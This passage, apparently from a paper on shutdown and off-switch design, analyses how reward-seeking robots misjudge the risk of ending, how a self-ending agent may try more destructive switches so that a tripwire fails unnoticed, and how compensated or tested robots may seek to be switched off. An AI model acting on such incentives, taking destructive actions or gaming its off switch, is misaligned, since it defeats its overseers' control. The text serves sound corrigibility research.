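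The agent may also know what the end is but misjudge how likely it is. With a death-reward of −10, an agent should refuse the earlier gamble at any risk above 3.5%. If the true risk is 20% but the agent estimates 3% because it has been lucky so far, it gambles anyway. Lowering the value of the end therefore compensates for only part of the agent's overconfidence.

Each time an agent that seeks its end tries a switch and survives, it has less reason to expect that switch to work. It may then try something more destructive, or conclude that nothing can end its stream of percepts. If it concludes the latter, the tripwire has stopped working, and people may not notice because the agent carries on with its job.

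Errors about the chance of a press matter less for indifferent and neutral agents. The indifferent robot expects 10 with or without a press, so the probability makes no difference. The neutral robot compares its options separately for each stream length. Both still have to recognise which events end the stream. If the designer compensates the robot for every ending, including accidents, it will walk under a falling anvil for a small reward.

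Harmless tests of the off switch can mislead a robot, as the earlier power outages did, by teaching it that its rewards resume after a press. An indifferent robot that also expects a reward of 10 for each press would then have a reason to get itself switched off as often as possible.
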